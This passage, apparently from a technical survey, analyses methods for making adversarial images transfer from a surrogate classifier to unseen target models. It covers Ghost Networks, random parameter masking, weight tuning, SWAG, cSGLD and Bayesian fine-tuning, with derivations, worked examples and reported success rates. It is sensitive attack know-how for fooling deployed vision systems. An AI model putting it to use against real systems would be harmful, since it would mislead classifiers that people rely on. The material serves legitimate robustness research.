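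Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that the number of networks matters more than whether they were trained independently. Averaging gradients over three independently trained ResNet-50s reached 33.6%, while averaging the same number of gradients over three new ghosts of a single ResNet-50 at each step reached 38.3%. Making the ghosts from all three networks raised this to 41.1%. These figures are averages over nine targets, including a ResNet-50 used as a surrogate. They also found that the ghosts' predictions differ from each other at least as much as those of independently trained networks. This is weaker evidence, because networks that have lost 10 points of accuracy will disagree partly because they make more mistakes.

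### When dropout counts as Bayesian inference

Dropout can be a form of approximate Bayesian inference, but only if the network trained with it. Variational inference approximates the weight posterior by choosing, from a family of simpler distributions $q$, the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. If $q$ is the distribution obtained by applying random dropout masks to one set of weights, the first term is the average training loss over the masks. Training with dropout minimises this loss, and weight decay approximates the second term. After training, each new mask gives a sample from the fitted $q$.

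This works only if the masks were present during training, in the same layers and at the same rate. Ordinary training minimises the loss of the complete network, which does not ensure that the loss stays low when units are removed. For example, a model that should output 1 when both of its inputs are 1 can do this perfectly with the weights $(5,-4)$. But if dropout removes each input with probability one half and doubles the ones it keeps, the four possible outputs are 2, 10, −8 and 0, and the mean squared error is 41. Training with those masks would instead give the weights $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, with an error of $\tfrac13$. Masked copies of $(5,-4)$ are still weight samples, but training did not fit their distribution to the data.

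In Ghost Networks, Li, Bai and colleagues insert dropout where the trained network had none, and they note that the network did not train with randomised skip connections either. They also tried switching on only the network's existing dropout layers, which comes closer to the Bayesian condition, but in preliminary experiments this did not make the examples transfer. They attribute this to those layers varying only high-level features, whereas dropout in every block varies features at all levels.

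### Compared with Gaussian noise on the same surrogate

*LGV* compared Ghost Networks with Gaussian weight noise on the same ResNet-50 surrogates. Because the surrogates were ResNets, Ghost Networks varied them by scaling their skip connections. Success rates against another ResNet-50 were 63.9% for Ghost Networks and 60.6% for weight noise, and against Inception v3 they were 6.8% and 6.6%. Ghost Networks did better on all eight targets, by 2.2 percentage points on average, but on three of them the lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

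The two results are surprisingly close, given that Gaussian noise changes every weight while skip scaling needs only one random number for each of 16 blocks. The benefit evidently doesn't require randomness in every weight. Ghosts also take much less computation to prepare. Li, Bai and colleagues generate them during the attack and describe no batch-normalisation refresh, which is the computationally heavy step in preparing noisy copies.

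Like weight noise, ghosts did worse than random resizing of the image against all eight targets.

### RaPA: removing random parameters

*RaPA*, by Su, Li and colleagues, studies targeted attacks and proposes that adversarial examples overfit to the surrogate by relying on a small fraction of its parameters. To test this, Su and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and scored each parameter $\theta_i$ by $(\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i)^2$, which estimates how much the loss depends on it. They removed the 0.5% of parameters with the highest scores and checked whether the pruned model still gave each example the attacker's chosen label.

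The share that still worked fell from 98.2% to 16.0% for an attack with random resizing, and from 98.0% to 51.3% for Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes the internal features of clean images into those of the image under attack. Removing the 0.5% with the lowest scores made almost no difference.

However, the experiment doesn't control for the possibility that removing the most important parameters ruins the network for any image. Su and colleagues note that masking these parameters quickly degrades the surrogate. Measuring accuracy on clean images after the removal would show how much of the drop is specific to adversarial examples. Dependence on a few parameters is also only loosely linked to transfer. Examples from an attack that renders the image onto 3D objects were among the most dependent, falling from 98.9% to 19.9%, yet they transferred to transformers better than examples from four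 attacks whose examples were less dependent.

RaPA sets each eligible parameter to zero with a small probability $p$ (5% for ResNet-50), using a new mask for every gradient. Only the fully connected and normalisation layers are eligible, because adding the convolutional layers lowered average success from 72.4% to 69.2%. Masking batch normalisation alone gave 72.1%, so nearly all of the effect comes from its scales and shifts, which make up about 53,000 of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters. A channel whose scale is zero outputs the same constant everywhere, so on this network RaPA works much like dropout of whole channels.

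Su and colleagues explain the benefit with a second-order expansion of the average loss over masks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\,L(M\odot\theta)\approx L(\theta)+\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2.$$

The paper interprets the sum as a penalty that spreads importance more evenly over the parameters. The sum resembles the curvature term for Gaussian noise, but with $\theta_i^2$ in place of a common $\sigma^2$, so larger weights get proportionally larger perturbations.

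The derivation assumes that the average change to each weight is zero, but it is $-p\theta_i$. The formula therefore omits part of the masks' effect, the term $-p\sum_i\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i$, which is of the same order in $p$ as the term it keeps. Dividing the surviving weights by $1-p$, as Ghost Networks do with activations, would remove this extra term.

### Targeted results, and what extra computation buys

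At a budget of 16/255, six transformer-based targets assigned the chosen label to an average of 45.0% of the RaPA examples made on a ResNet-50. The best competing attack, Feature Tuning Mixup (a 2025 attack that learns a perturbation of the internal features), reached 33.3%. With a DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the figures were 40.3% and 22.8%. RaPA's success rate varied widely by target. With the ResNet-50, it was 75.4% against LeViT and 15.6% against CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions.

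Other methods choose which parameters to remove. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) remove the parameters that matter least (*Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*), and another pruning attack removes only parameters with small absolute values. The table compares the average targeted success of attacks that use a ResNet-50 surrogate against 16 target models, including the surrogate itself.

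| Change to the surrogate | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| None (random resizing of the image only) | 42.0% |
| Remove the most important 0.1% of parameters | 27.7% |
| Ghost Networks with random resizing | 29.7% |
| Remove small weights | 48.0% |
| Remove unimportant parameters | 57.3% |
| Remove random parameters (RaPA) | 72.4% |

(The 57.3% is calculated from the results for individual targets.) Removing the parameters an example relies on most gives lower success than leaving the network unchanged, even though it is the obvious remedy for over-reliance. Removing just 0.001% of them still gave only 38.9% success. Ghost Networks also lowered success here, although it helps in untargeted attacks.

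RaPA gains more from extra computation than rival attacks do. Raising the number of iterations from 300 to 500, and the gradient computations per iteration from one to five, increased its average success rate by 15.9 points but required 2,500 gradients per image instead of 300. In the main comparisons, all methods used five gradient computations per iteration, so RaPA's lead there does not come from computing more gradients.

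RaPA's advantage over Clean Feature Mixup shrinks when the attacker has several real networks. With an ensemble of five convolutional surrogates, RaPA reached 63.3% against the transformers and Clean Feature Mixup reached 60.7%, a gap of 2.6 points, compared with 12.8 points when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. In untargeted attacks RaPA showed no clear gain, because Clean Feature Mixup already averaged 98.2% at this budget.

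### Adversarial Weight Tuning: choosing the weight change

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, compute the change to the weights by optimisation. If $x'_t$ is the adversarial image at step $t$ and $x$ the clean one, the weights should solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\eta\|_2\le\rho}\ \big[L(x'_t,y,\theta+\eta)+L(x,y,\theta+\eta)\big].$$

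The inner maximum is the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, so the objective favours weights that classify both images correctly, even after a small change to the weights.

Each attack step approximates this with two gradients. The attack moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the combined loss, computes the second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights so that the loss falls. This pushes the network back toward the correct label. The attack then changes the pixels to push the updated network away from that label. For the pixel update, Chen and colleagues average gradients at 20 random points near the image and 20 more points derived from them, a technique taken from earlier attacks. The attack restores the original weights after finishing each image.

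With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten steps at 16/255, the attack succeeded against the transformer ViT-B/16 59.0% of the time, compared with 49.2% for PGN, an existing attack with nearly the same pixel update. Against four convolutional targets, the improvement over PGN was about 4 points. With a ResNet-101 surrogate, the improvement was smaller, at 5.0 points against ViT-B/16 and 0.3 against Inception v4.

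Weight tuning also improved simpler attacks. Adding it to an attack that averages gradients over several scaled copies of the image raised success from 39.3% to 58.2% against Inception v4 and from 18.6% to 31.6% against ViT-B/16. Adding it to random resizing raised success by about 5 and 4 points, respectively.

Two more gradients per step add little work to an attack that already computes 40 per step, but they would triple the work of plain I-FGSM. The weights are also tuned for a particular image, so the attacker can't prepare them once and reuse them, as they could with a pool of weight samples.

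Chen and colleagues support the method with a proposition that, for any small change to the weights, some small change to the input can imitate it. Their proof doesn't establish much, because it relies on the network's output barely changing when the weights barely change, in which case leaving the input unchanged satisfies the claim too. The proof also doesn't cover a target whose weights are far from the surrogate's.

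### Is randomness necessary?

Adversarial Weight Tuning improves transfer with weight changes that involve no random draw, so random weights are not essential, although the method's pixel update is random. Chen and colleagues did not compare their optimised weight changes with Gaussian noise or random masks of the same size, so it is unclear whether optimised changes are better than random ones.

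Pruning parameters at random, as RaPA does, worked better than every selection rule it was compared with. Feature Tuning Mixup, which adds learned perturbations to Clean Feature Mixup, raised the average against transformers by only 1.1 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 0.5 with DenseNet-121.

Ghost Networks, RaPA and Adversarial Weight Tuning all change the network during the attack. This matters in the Ghost Networks table, where using one fixed ghost network lowers the success rate but switching to a new one at every step raises it. Adversarial Weight Tuning also attacks different weights at each step, although it computes them rather than drawing them at random.

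Chen and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the surrogate's weights after the attack and measured how much its output on the adversarial image changed. At noise sizes of 0.001 and 0.1, on both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the output changed least for examples made with their method. Across 100 examples, this sensitivity had a correlation of −0.64 with the effect on a VGG-16 target, so examples that tolerate weight noise tend to transfer better. The measure is unreliable for ranking attacks, though, because PGN's examples were often more sensitive than those from attacks that transfer less well.

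### Do these changes add to posterior samples?

Ghost Networks make attacks that use samples from cSGLD, the noisy training method with restarts, more successful. Gubri and colleagues applied skip scaling to ResNet-50 samples and attacked with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Success against another ResNet-50 rose from 78.71% to 87.33%, and success against four other architectures rose by 6 to 11 points. When they applied skip scaling to a single trained network instead, success against ResNet-50 rose more, from 47.81% to 67.02%.

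*LGV* reports the opposite for weights saved during a few extra epochs of training at a high learning rate. Adding Ghost Networks lowered the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 from 95.4% to 94.2%, and against the other seven targets by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Many of these drops are no larger than the variation between runs, but success fell on all eight targets, both with and without momentum in the attack.

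A lack of room for improvement can't explain this. The saved weights reached only 25.3% against Inception v3, and ghosts still lowered that to 24.4%. Results also differed when the starting rates were similar. The cSGLD samples started at 65.1% against ResNeXt-50 and gained 10.9 points, while the high-learning-rate weights started at 67.8% against VGG-19 and lost 1.2 points.

Gubri and colleagues suggest that ghost networks take little compute but are a poor substitute for exploring nearby weights. Weights saved at a high learning rate already cover that region, so skip scaling damages the network and adds little useful variety. The results for random resizing, which varies the image instead of the network, fit this account. Resizing raised the same weights' success against Inception v3 from 25.3% to 38.9%, although it slightly lowered success against ResNet-50.

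The number of samples may matter as well. The cSGLD run had three cycles with three samples each, so the attack used each of the nine samples five or six times over 50 steps. Ghosts turn each repeat into a different network. The high-learning-rate method saves four sets of weights per epoch for five to ten epochs, or 20 to 40 sets in total, so there are far fewer repeats for ghosts to vary. The cSGLD samples within a cycle may also lie close together, since the method saves them when the learning rate is small. Applying ghosts to equal numbers of both kinds of samples would help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of where the samples lie.

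Random masks can also help a better-trained surrogate. Su and colleagues applied RaPA to a ResNet-50 trained to imitate another network's output probabilities, which raised its average targeted success against transformers from 20.6% to 58.3%. RaPA on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 45.0%. But the better-trained surrogate is still a single network, so masks have more room to help than they would with a large pool of samples.

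## How are weights sampled from an approximate posterior?

Gaussian noise and random masks perturb all weights in the same or nearly the same way, regardless of the training data. An approximate posterior depends on the data. Its variance is large in directions where the weights can change while the network still fits the training labels, and small in other directions.

SWAG, the Gaussian fitted to saved weights, samples around one solution, while cSGLD, the noisy training run with restarts, samples from several. Both make better surrogates than a single network, but it is unclear whether they do so because they approximate the posterior well. In a small test on handwritten digits, the sampler expected to approximate the posterior most accurately gave the worst surrogate.

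### SWAG: a Gaussian fitted to a training run

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced SWAG in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* to measure how uncertain a network is about its predictions, not to craft attacks. The method starts from a trained network and continues stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one small random batch of images at a time. SWAG keeps the learning rate constant and fairly high, whereas ordinary training lowers it towards the end so that the weights settle. The weights therefore keep moving around the region of low loss. On ImageNet, they ran this phase for 10 epochs (passes through the training set) and saved the weights four times per epoch, giving 40 snapshots.

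The centre of the Gaussian is the mean of the $T$ snapshots $w_1,\dots,w_T$, known as the SWA solution:

$$\bar w=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i.$$

SGD tends to stay near the edge of the low-loss region, and the average lies closer to the middle. For the spread, SWAG first computes the variance of each weight separately, as the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\big(\overline{w^2}-\bar w^2\big).$$

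This needs only a running average of the squared weights, but it ignores correlations between weights. A full covariance matrix would capture them, but for the 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50 it would have about $6.5\times10^{14}$ entries, far too many to store.

SWAG instead keeps a deviation matrix $D$ with $K$ columns. Each column is a recent snapshot minus the mean of all snapshots up to that point, because the final mean is not yet available during the run. The matrix

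$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{K-1}DD^{\mathsf T}$$

then approximates the covariance. It is "low-rank" because it has variance only along combinations of those $K$ columns. With $K=20$, the setting that Gubri and colleagues used for transfer attacks, SWAG stores 22 vectors the size of the network: the mean, the mean square and the 20 deviations.

The approximate posterior is $\mathcal N\big(\bar w,\tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})\big)$. To draw a sample $\tilde w$ from it, SWAG computes

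$$\tilde w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,Dz_2,$$

where $z_1$ contains one standard normal number per weight and $z_2$ contains $K$ of them. The first random term moves each weight independently. The second moves all the weights together along directions that SGD took.

The factor of one half keeps the sum from counting the variance of the weights twice, since both matrices include it. When Maddox and colleagues tried several factors on CIFAR-100, one half and one quarter gave the best predictions. Each sample also needs recomputed batch-normalisation statistics, as other noisy copies do.

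### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and the run saves four snapshots: (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0). Their mean is (1, 2). The mean square of the first weight is $(1+1.44+0.64+1)/4=1.02$, so its variance is $1.02-1^2=0.02$. The second weight also has a variance of $4.02-2^2=0.02$.

The covariance is $(0-0.04-0.04+0)/4=-0.02$, which makes the correlation exactly −1. The two weights sum to 3 in every snapshot, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount. A diagonal Gaussian leaves out this correlation and could easily produce (1.14, 2.14), one standard deviation up in both weights, which sums to 3.28.

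The deviation matrix recovers part of the pattern. The running means after each snapshot are (1.0, 2.0), (1.1, 1.9), (1.0, 2.0) and (1.0, 2.0). Subtracting them from the snapshots gives

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1&-0.2&0\\0&-0.1&0.2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{3}DD^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}0.0167&-0.0167\\-0.0167&0.0167\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the diagonal part and halving the sum gives each weight a variance of 0.0183, with a covariance of −0.0083 between the weights. The correlation is now −0.45, weaker than −1 mainly because the diagonal part has no correlation. The running mean also weakens it, because the mean had already moved halfway towards the second snapshot, which halved that snapshot's deviation.

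One sample uses $z_1=(0.5,-1)$ and $z_2=(0.3,1,-0.5,0.8)$. The diagonal term is $0.1\times(0.5,-1)=(0.05,-0.10)$. The low-rank term is $(0.2,-0.2)/\sqrt6=(0.082,-0.082)$. The sample is (1.132, 1.818), and its entries sum to 2.95.

The effect of the missing correlation depends on the loss. If the loss were $50(w_1+w_2-3)^2$, every snapshot would have zero loss, but random samples would have an average loss of 50 times the variance of $w_1+w_2$ among those samples.

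| Distribution | Variance of each weight | Covariance | Variance of the sum | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four snapshots | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.020 | 0 | 0.040 | 2.0 |
| SWAG | 0.018 | −0.008 | 0.020 | 1.0 |

### Why the wandering of SGD can resemble a posterior

SWAG never computes a posterior density. It relies on SGD spreading out in roughly the same shape as the posterior. A single weight $w$ shows when this works. Let its average loss per training image be $hw^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and let the random choice of batch add noise of variance $c$ to the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, each SGD step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$ and adds $\eta$ times the noise. The variance $v$ of $w$ stops changing when $v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\eta^2c$, so

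$$v=\frac{\eta c}{h(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta c}{2h}.$$

The posterior variance of the same weight is $1/(Nh)$ for $N$ training images. Both variances are inversely proportional to the curvature, so SGD's iterates spread further in flat directions than in steep ones. Maddox and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $(x+y)^2+0.05(x-y)^2$, which is 20 times more curved along the sum of $x$ and $y$ than along their difference. With equal noise in all directions and a small learning rate, the iterates settle into a Gaussian distribution with 20 times more variance along the difference than along the sum.

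The match depends on the noise. If $c$ were proportional to $h$, the two would cancel, and SGD would spread equally in every direction whatever the shape of the loss. In the formula, the variance is also proportional to the learning rate, so the attacker sets the width of the fitted Gaussian by choosing that rate.

Existing theory gives a formula for the learning rate that should produce the right width, but Maddox and colleagues found that its assumptions fail for deep networks. The formula gave learning rates about ten times too large to use. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but the curvature for a trained PreResNet-164 (a residual network with 164 layers) ranged from −272 to 3,580.

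The evidence for SWAG is mostly empirical. Maddox and colleagues plotted the loss along the main directions of the fitted covariance and found that the low-loss region was wider in directions where SWAG had more variance. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions, because SGD moves in a tiny part of the weight space. In a ResNet-50, any given 20-dimensional subspace contains on average less than a millionth of a random direction's squared length.

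### cSGLD: noisy training with restarts

A Gaussian fitted to one run describes only the region that the run visited. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, developed cSGLD to sample several regions in a single run. The method builds on Langevin dynamics, which turns gradient descent into a sampler by adding noise of exactly the right size. Writing $U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)$ for the negative log posterior, where $D$ is again the training set, each step is

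$$w_k=w_{k-1}-\alpha_k\nabla\tilde U(w_{k-1})+\sqrt{2\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the step size, $\tilde U$ is an estimate of $U$ from one batch, and $\varepsilon_k$ is standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards high posterior density, while the noise keeps them from settling at its peak.

For a single weight with $U=aw^2/2$, the posterior variance is $1/a$. Ignoring batch noise, the update above settles at a variance of

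$$\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha a/2}.$$

With $\alpha a=0.1$, this is 5% too large, and with $\alpha a=1$ it is twice the right value. Unlike plain SGD, the sampler gets the width right for any sufficiently small step. But small steps can keep the sampler in one mode (one region of low loss) for the whole run.

cSGLD alternates between large and small steps. It divides the run into cycles and sets the step size to

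$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\big[\cos(\pi r_k)+1\big],$$

where $r_k$ is the fraction of the current cycle that has passed. The step size starts each cycle at $\alpha_0$, reaches half of that midway and falls almost to zero at the end. During the early, exploratory part of a cycle, cSGLD leaves out the noise and trains normally, with steps large enough to leave the previous mode. Later in the cycle, it adds the noise and saves samples. Then the step size jumps back to $\alpha_0$.

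Zhang and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional mixture of 25 Gaussians. Ordinary Langevin sampling with a decreasing step size stayed trapped in modes that depended on its starting point, so it covered only part of the distribution. In a neural network, it is harder to tell whether a new cycle has produced a different classifier, because swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a distant point in weight space but exactly the same classifier.

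For their main ImageNet surrogate, Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for five cycles of 45 epochs. They added noise in the last three epochs of each cycle and saved one sample after each of those epochs, for a total of 15. By the cosine formula, the step size at the start of each of those three epochs is about 1.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of its initial value, so the weights can change only slightly between samples from the same cycle. On CIFAR-10, they used six cycles of 50 epochs, with five samples per cycle.

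These samples are not exact posterior samples either. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover the exploratory stage. Each cycle also contributes the same number of samples, although one mode may hold far more of the posterior's probability than another. Zhang and colleagues propose weighting the samples to correct for this, while Gubri and colleagues count them all equally in the attack. Equal counting might help an attacker by stopping one mode from dominating, but Gubri and colleagues do not compare it with weighting in their experiments.

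### Variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Variational inference, which provides the Bayesian reading of dropout, can also fit a Gaussian to the weights. Gubri and colleagues used the simplest form, with a mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ for every weight and no correlations. Each training step draws a network with weights $\mu_i+s_iz_i$, where $z_i$ is standard normal noise, computes its loss, and adjusts both $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ by gradient descent. Fitting the training labels alone would usually make $s_i$ very small, because noise worsens the network's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler term in the objective preserves some spread by penalising a distribution much narrower than the prior.

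The result is Gaussian weight noise with a learned variance for each weight. A diagonal SWAG posterior has the same form but estimates the variances from snapshots of the weights.

Variational inference is hard to train on deep residual networks. Gubri and colleagues therefore started from a trained network and gave the Kullback–Leibler term a small weight to prevent underfitting. On ImageNet, they then optimised the Gaussian over the weights for 45 more epochs. The surrogate outperformed deep ensembles on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it outperformed them when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but did worse under the usual cap on the change to each pixel.

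Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is in principle more accurate because it assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is $U(w)$ and gives the ball a random push. It then simulates the ball's motion in many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. An acceptance test corrects the simulation's numerical errors, so with enough time the samples follow the exact posterior.

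Every small step requires the gradient over the entire training set, so a path of 100 steps would pass through ImageNet 100 times to propose one sample. By comparison, training one ResNet-50 for the deep ensemble took 130 epochs, with thousands of weight updates in each. Langevin methods such as cSGLD avoid these full passes by computing gradients on batches, which introduces some error.

Gubri and colleagues report that HMC did not scale to larger networks even on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They could run it only on a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The table compares surrogates against a separately trained target, all with this architecture. The last column gives the share of test images for which a single sampled network's input gradient was practically zero.

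| Surrogate | Success with a cap per pixel | Success with a cap on Euclidean length | Vanished gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| cSGLD | 61.8% | 99.2% | 4.6% |
| One ordinary network | 58.8% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| Variational inference | 1.8% | 5.7% | 60.6% |
| HMC | 1.2% | 2.7% | 85.6% |

HMC came last, although it should have come first if a more accurate posterior made a better surrogate. Vanishing gradients don't explain this result. The ordinary network's gradients vanished almost as often as HMC's, and those from variational inference vanished less often, yet the ordinary network transferred far better than either method. The HMC samples didn't cancel each other out either, because the share of vanished gradients was the same after averaging 15 of them.

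This is a serious problem for the claim that transfer improves because the samples approximate the posterior. But the result comes from one tiny network on an easy dataset, and Gubri and colleagues took the HMC settings from existing code. Those settings may imply a different prior from the one implied by the weight decay used to train the targets. If so, HMC sampled accurately from the wrong distribution.

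### Samples from one mode or from several

SWAG and this form of variational inference sample around one solution, while cSGLD and deep ensembles can cover several. The table shows how Gubri and colleagues prepared each surrogate on ImageNet.

| Method | Training | Samples for the attack | Modes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 10 more epochs from a trained network | Up to 50 | One |
| Variational inference | 45 more epochs from a trained network | Any number | One |
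| cSGLD | 5 cycles of 45 epochs | 15 | Up to 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 130 epochs per network | Up to 15 | Up to 15 |

Averaging input gradients over samples from several modes can reduce error more than averaging over the same number of samples from one mode. For illustration, suppose each sampled network's gradient is the sum of a part that all networks for the task share and its own error with variance 1. Suppose also that these errors have a correlation of 0.8 between samples from the same mode and 0.2 between samples from different modes. Averaging 15 samples from one mode lowers the error variance to $(1+14\times0.8)/15=0.81$. With three samples from each of five modes, it falls to $(1+2\times0.8+12\times0.2)/15=0.33$, and with one sample from each of 15 modes, it falls to 0.25. On these assumptions, a handful of modes gives most of the benefit, and extra samples from the same mode add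 little.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. Gubri and colleagues added cSGLD samples to the surrogate in order and measured success against a target of the same architecture. Success was 76.58% with the samples from the first cycle. The first sample from the second cycle raised it to 81.56%, a gain of 5.0 percentage points, and the remaining four raised it to 87.20%, a further 5.6 points in total. Part of the first gain may reflect longer training rather than a new mode.

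On ImageNet, the improvement came mainly from new cycles. cSGLD and deep ensembles did better than methods that stay around one solution. Snapshot ensembles, which use a similar cyclical schedule but add no noise and save only one network per cycle, also did well. This suggests that the restarts matter more than the Langevin noise, though no experiment removed only the noise.

Fast geometric ensembling stays around one solution and saves networks over many very short learning-rate cycles. With enough training, it beat cSGLD on CIFAR-10, but it was not competitive on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues suggest that low-loss regions are less well connected on larger datasets.

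Fast geometric ensembling and SWAG may have fallen behind on ImageNet simply because their weights changed too little. The weights that SGD visits spread out less at lower learning rates, and both methods used lower rates on ImageNet. The peak rate for fast geometric ensembling was 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on ImageNet, while SWAG's was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet.

Sampling around a single fine-tuned solution can produce a stronger surrogate than sampling from several modes. Li and colleagues compared their full method, which samples around one fine-tuned ResNet-50, with the published results for three cycles of cSGLD. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, their method had a success rate of 97.14% against another ResNet-50, compared with 78.71% for cSGLD. Against EfficientNet-B0, the rates were 61.15% and 31.11%, respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number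 of modes, because their method also fine-tunes the network to tolerate weight noise and can draw new samples at every step, whereas the cSGLD attack cycled through nine fixed samples.

### What SWAG adds to fine-tuning

That full method combines fine-tuning, SWAG and isotropic noise. Li and colleagues save weights during fine-tuning, fit a SWAG posterior to them, and add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight. The sum of two independent Gaussians has the sum of their covariances, so a sample follows

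$$w\sim\mathcal N\big(\bar w,\ \Sigma_{\text{SWAG}}+\sigma^2I\big).$$

The extra term provides variance in the many directions that SGD barely explored.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255, I-FGSM's average success rate was 78.98% after fine-tuning with isotropic noise alone and 83.38% when SWAG was added. The success rate rose on all six targets, with the largest increase on PyramidNet, the hardest target, from 41.50% to 48.93%. With single-step FGSM, the average rose from 47.00% to 50.74%.

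The gains on ImageNet were larger for some targets. With a ResNet-50 surrogate at 8/255, I-FGSM's success rate against Inception v3 rose from 51.02% to 73.24%. It rose by 4 to 8 points against VGG-19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet v2, where it had already been about 90% or more. FGSM's average over all ten targets rose from 56.98% to 62.44%.

The runs with and without SWAG differed in several other ways, as the CIFAR-10 settings show, so these gains may not come from a better-shaped posterior, although Li and colleagues conclude that SWAG helps to estimate the posterior appropriately.

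| CIFAR-10 setting | Isotropic noise only | With SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate during fine-tuning | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Centre of the Gaussian | The fine-tuned weights | The mean of the saved weights |
| Isotropic noise $\sigma$ in the attack | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Size of the weight change that fine-tuning guards against | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variances estimated from saved weights | No | Yes |
| Average I-FGSM success | 78.98% | 83.38% |

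Any of these differences could have contributed. A learning rate 50 times higher can move the network to a different part of weight space, and averaging the saved weights may give a better centre regardless of the noise around it. The isotropic part of the noise also had only about a twentieth of the variance. On ImageNet, fine-tuning guarded against weight changes of the same size in both cases, which removes only one of the differences. The 4.4-point increment on CIFAR-10 therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences, not the effect of the posterior's shape alone.

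The higher learning rate is hard to avoid, because at the lower rate the saved weights would lie close together and SWAG would have little spread to estimate. An attacker could still fine-tune at 0.05, average the saved weights, and compare isotropic noise with SWAG noise around that same average, choosing the best noise strength for each.

Another result suggests that SWAG's benefit to transfer depends little on capturing correlations between weights. Li and colleagues found little difference in success between the full SWAG covariance and its diagonal alone, so their reported SWAG results use only the diagonal, which omits these correlations. This held even though the two distributions are quite different. Maddox and colleagues examined a diagonal SWAG posterior and found almost no variance along the main directions of the full one.

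In their later paper, Li and colleagues give the separate parts adjustable strengths:

$$\Sigma_w=\alpha\,(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})+\beta I.$$

Setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary SWAG, and other values of $\alpha$ make the width of the fitted part less dependent on the learning rate. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only isotropic noise around the averaged weights, so comparing the best result at $\alpha=0$ with the best at positive $\alpha$ would show how much the fitted covariance contributes. A Gaussian of this kind is also fitted to the noise added to the input image.

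## What does fine-tuning the surrogate for weight noise add?

Adding noise to the weights of an ordinary trained network already helps, even though the network wasn't trained to tolerate it. Bayesian fine-tuning trains the surrogate a little longer so that its loss stays low when noise is added to its weights. The attacker then samples weights around the fine-tuned ones. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this raised I-FGSM's average transfer success rate by 22 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet, on top of the gain from noise alone.

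The new centre probably accounts for much of this gain, because networks trained in a similar way transfer well without any sampling. It is less clear how much the special training objective contributes. In one ImageNet test, it added about 8 points to the result of ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 1 point when the fine-tuning also prepared the network for changes to the input image.

### From an average loss to a worst case

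Li and colleagues start from the same isotropic Gaussian as before, with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Without fine-tuning, its centre $\hat w$ is the pretrained network. Fine-tuning makes $\hat w$ adjustable and looks for the centre whose neighbours fit the $N$ training labels best:

$$\max_{\hat w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathcal N(\hat w,\sigma^2I)}\,p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

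They then switch from probabilities to losses and replace the expectation with an average over $M$ noise draws:

$$\min_{\hat w}\ \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(x_i,y_i,\hat w+\Delta w_j),\qquad \Delta w_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Each training step would now need $M$ gradients. To avoid this, they train against the single worst weight change in a confidence region, which contains every change whose probability density is at least some threshold $c$. The density of an isotropic Gaussian depends only on distance from the centre, so the region is a ball. Writing $\bar L$ for the mean training loss and $p(0)$ for the density at the centre, the problem becomes

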